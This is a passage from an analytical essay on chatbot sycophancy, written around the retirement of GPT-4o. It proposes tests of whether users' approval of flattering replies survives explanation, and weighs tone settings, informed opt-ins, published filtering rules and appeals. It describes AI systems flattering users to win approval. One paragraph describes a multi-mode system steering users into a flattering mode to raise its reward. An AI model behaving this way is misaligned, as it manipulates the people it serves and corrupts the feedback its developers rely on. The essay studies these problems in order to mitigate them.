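One test is whether a preference lasts, which can identify a thumbs-up that someone gave in a moment of pleasure and would withdraw the next day. The most committed GPT-4o supporters would pass easily because they campaigned for more than a year. But those who changed their minds probably stopped posting, so the campaign's length is weak evidence of how stable the original protesters' preferences were. A lasting preference can also be distorted, as it was for the Claude users who went on believing falsehoods, and a preference may change only because the person has learned something.

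Another test is whether people still endorse an answer after learning how the developer produced it. For example, a developer could show a random group of users a flattering reply and a plain one, and 60% might choose the flattering reply. A second random group would see the same replies and also learn that the developer trained the flattering model on users' approval and that it praises nearly everything. If 45% of this group chose the flattering reply, the missing information would account for 15 points of the original vote. The developer could then correct the vote from 60/40 to 45/55 without labelling any individual as manipulated, and the preference of the 45% would still count.

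The most direct test of whether flattery works only when people don't notice it is to compare what users want before and after the flattery is explained to them. The explanation has to be neutral, because "we designed this reply to please you" would put many people off a perfectly good answer. General knowledge may not be enough, since a user can know that GPT-4o flatters people and still believe that its praise of their own novel is sincere. The explanation should therefore address the specific answer, perhaps by showing that the model gave the same praise to a much weaker novel. The GPT-4o protests don't provide this test, because nobody made the before-and-after comparison.

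A developer can also check whether users' approval agrees with later outcomes, but companionship has no specification to check against, as a television does. The developer might measure loneliness or sleep instead, but would then have to decide which outcomes matter. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, which does not show that a warm chatbot is bad or that its users were right to value it. People may also knowingly accept a worse outcome, such as losing sleep to finish a novel.

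These tests measure different things, so a developer shouldn't require a rating to pass all of them. For a factual claim, agreement with the outcome should count most. For tone or companionship, it is more relevant whether raters still endorse their preference after an explanation. If they do, the preference should count even if the developer finds it odd.

### Letting people choose

OpenAI's warmth and enthusiasm settings avoid some of these judgements by letting users say what they want. They can also make ratings more informative. If someone who selected "Friendly" gives a gushing answer a thumbs-up, the developer can treat it as evidence about how to be friendly and needn't make the default more gushing. This only works if the developer keeps tone separate from content, so that someone who asks for warmth doesn't also get agreement with false claims.

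Tan and colleagues discuss a related method, in which the developer trains separate reward models for different values and combines them with weights that depend on the context. Users could set the context by choosing a mode. But if the system maximises its total reward across modes, it has an incentive to steer people into whichever mode is easiest to satisfy. A chatbot that earned higher scores in a flattering mode, for example, might encourage users to switch to it. Tan and colleagues suggest designing systems that have preferences within each context but none between contexts, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

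Settings also can't recreate a particular model. The protesters who said GPT-4o had no equivalent had often grown used to its whole manner, which a warmth control only approximates. Some users were making their own substitutes before the February retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

An informed opt-in would let users who want the old model keep it. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, but it gave access to paying subscribers whether or not they understood the risks. A better version would describe the model's known faults, give examples, and ask users to reconfirm their choice every few months. The people most at risk might still opt in, and the people users quarrel with would have no say. OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to another model limits that danger but also removes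 part of the user's choice. Publishing the weights, as the October campaigners proposed, would end OpenAI's control over access and its ability to intervene when a conversation becomes dangerous.

Opt-ins and settings cover what people use, but not how their ratings shape the model. For that, a developer could publish its filtering rules, including which kinds of conversation it discards, how often, and how many false alarms it finds when people check a sample. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of first reactions to the switch, treats the period before attachment spreads as the time to regulate a model's behaviour. Filtering training data happens in that period, so it spares users the loss of a model they have grown to love, but it also means that nobody protests if the filter is wrong. Publishing the rules would let outsiders object to them and would partly meet the protesters' most common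 demand, accountability.

When the filter flags a rating, the product could let the user appeal by explaining why it was flagged and asking whether they stand by it. This would be most useful for matters of taste. If someone confirms that they wanted the warmer condolence note, the developer has little reason to overrule them. An appeal would be less useful when a rating rests on a false belief, since the user would sincerely confirm it. The developer could let users decide about tone and still refuse to reward unsupported claims. The question should not read like an accusation, because at the error rates in the first row of the table, about 50 of every 51 people who received it would have had a harmless conversation.
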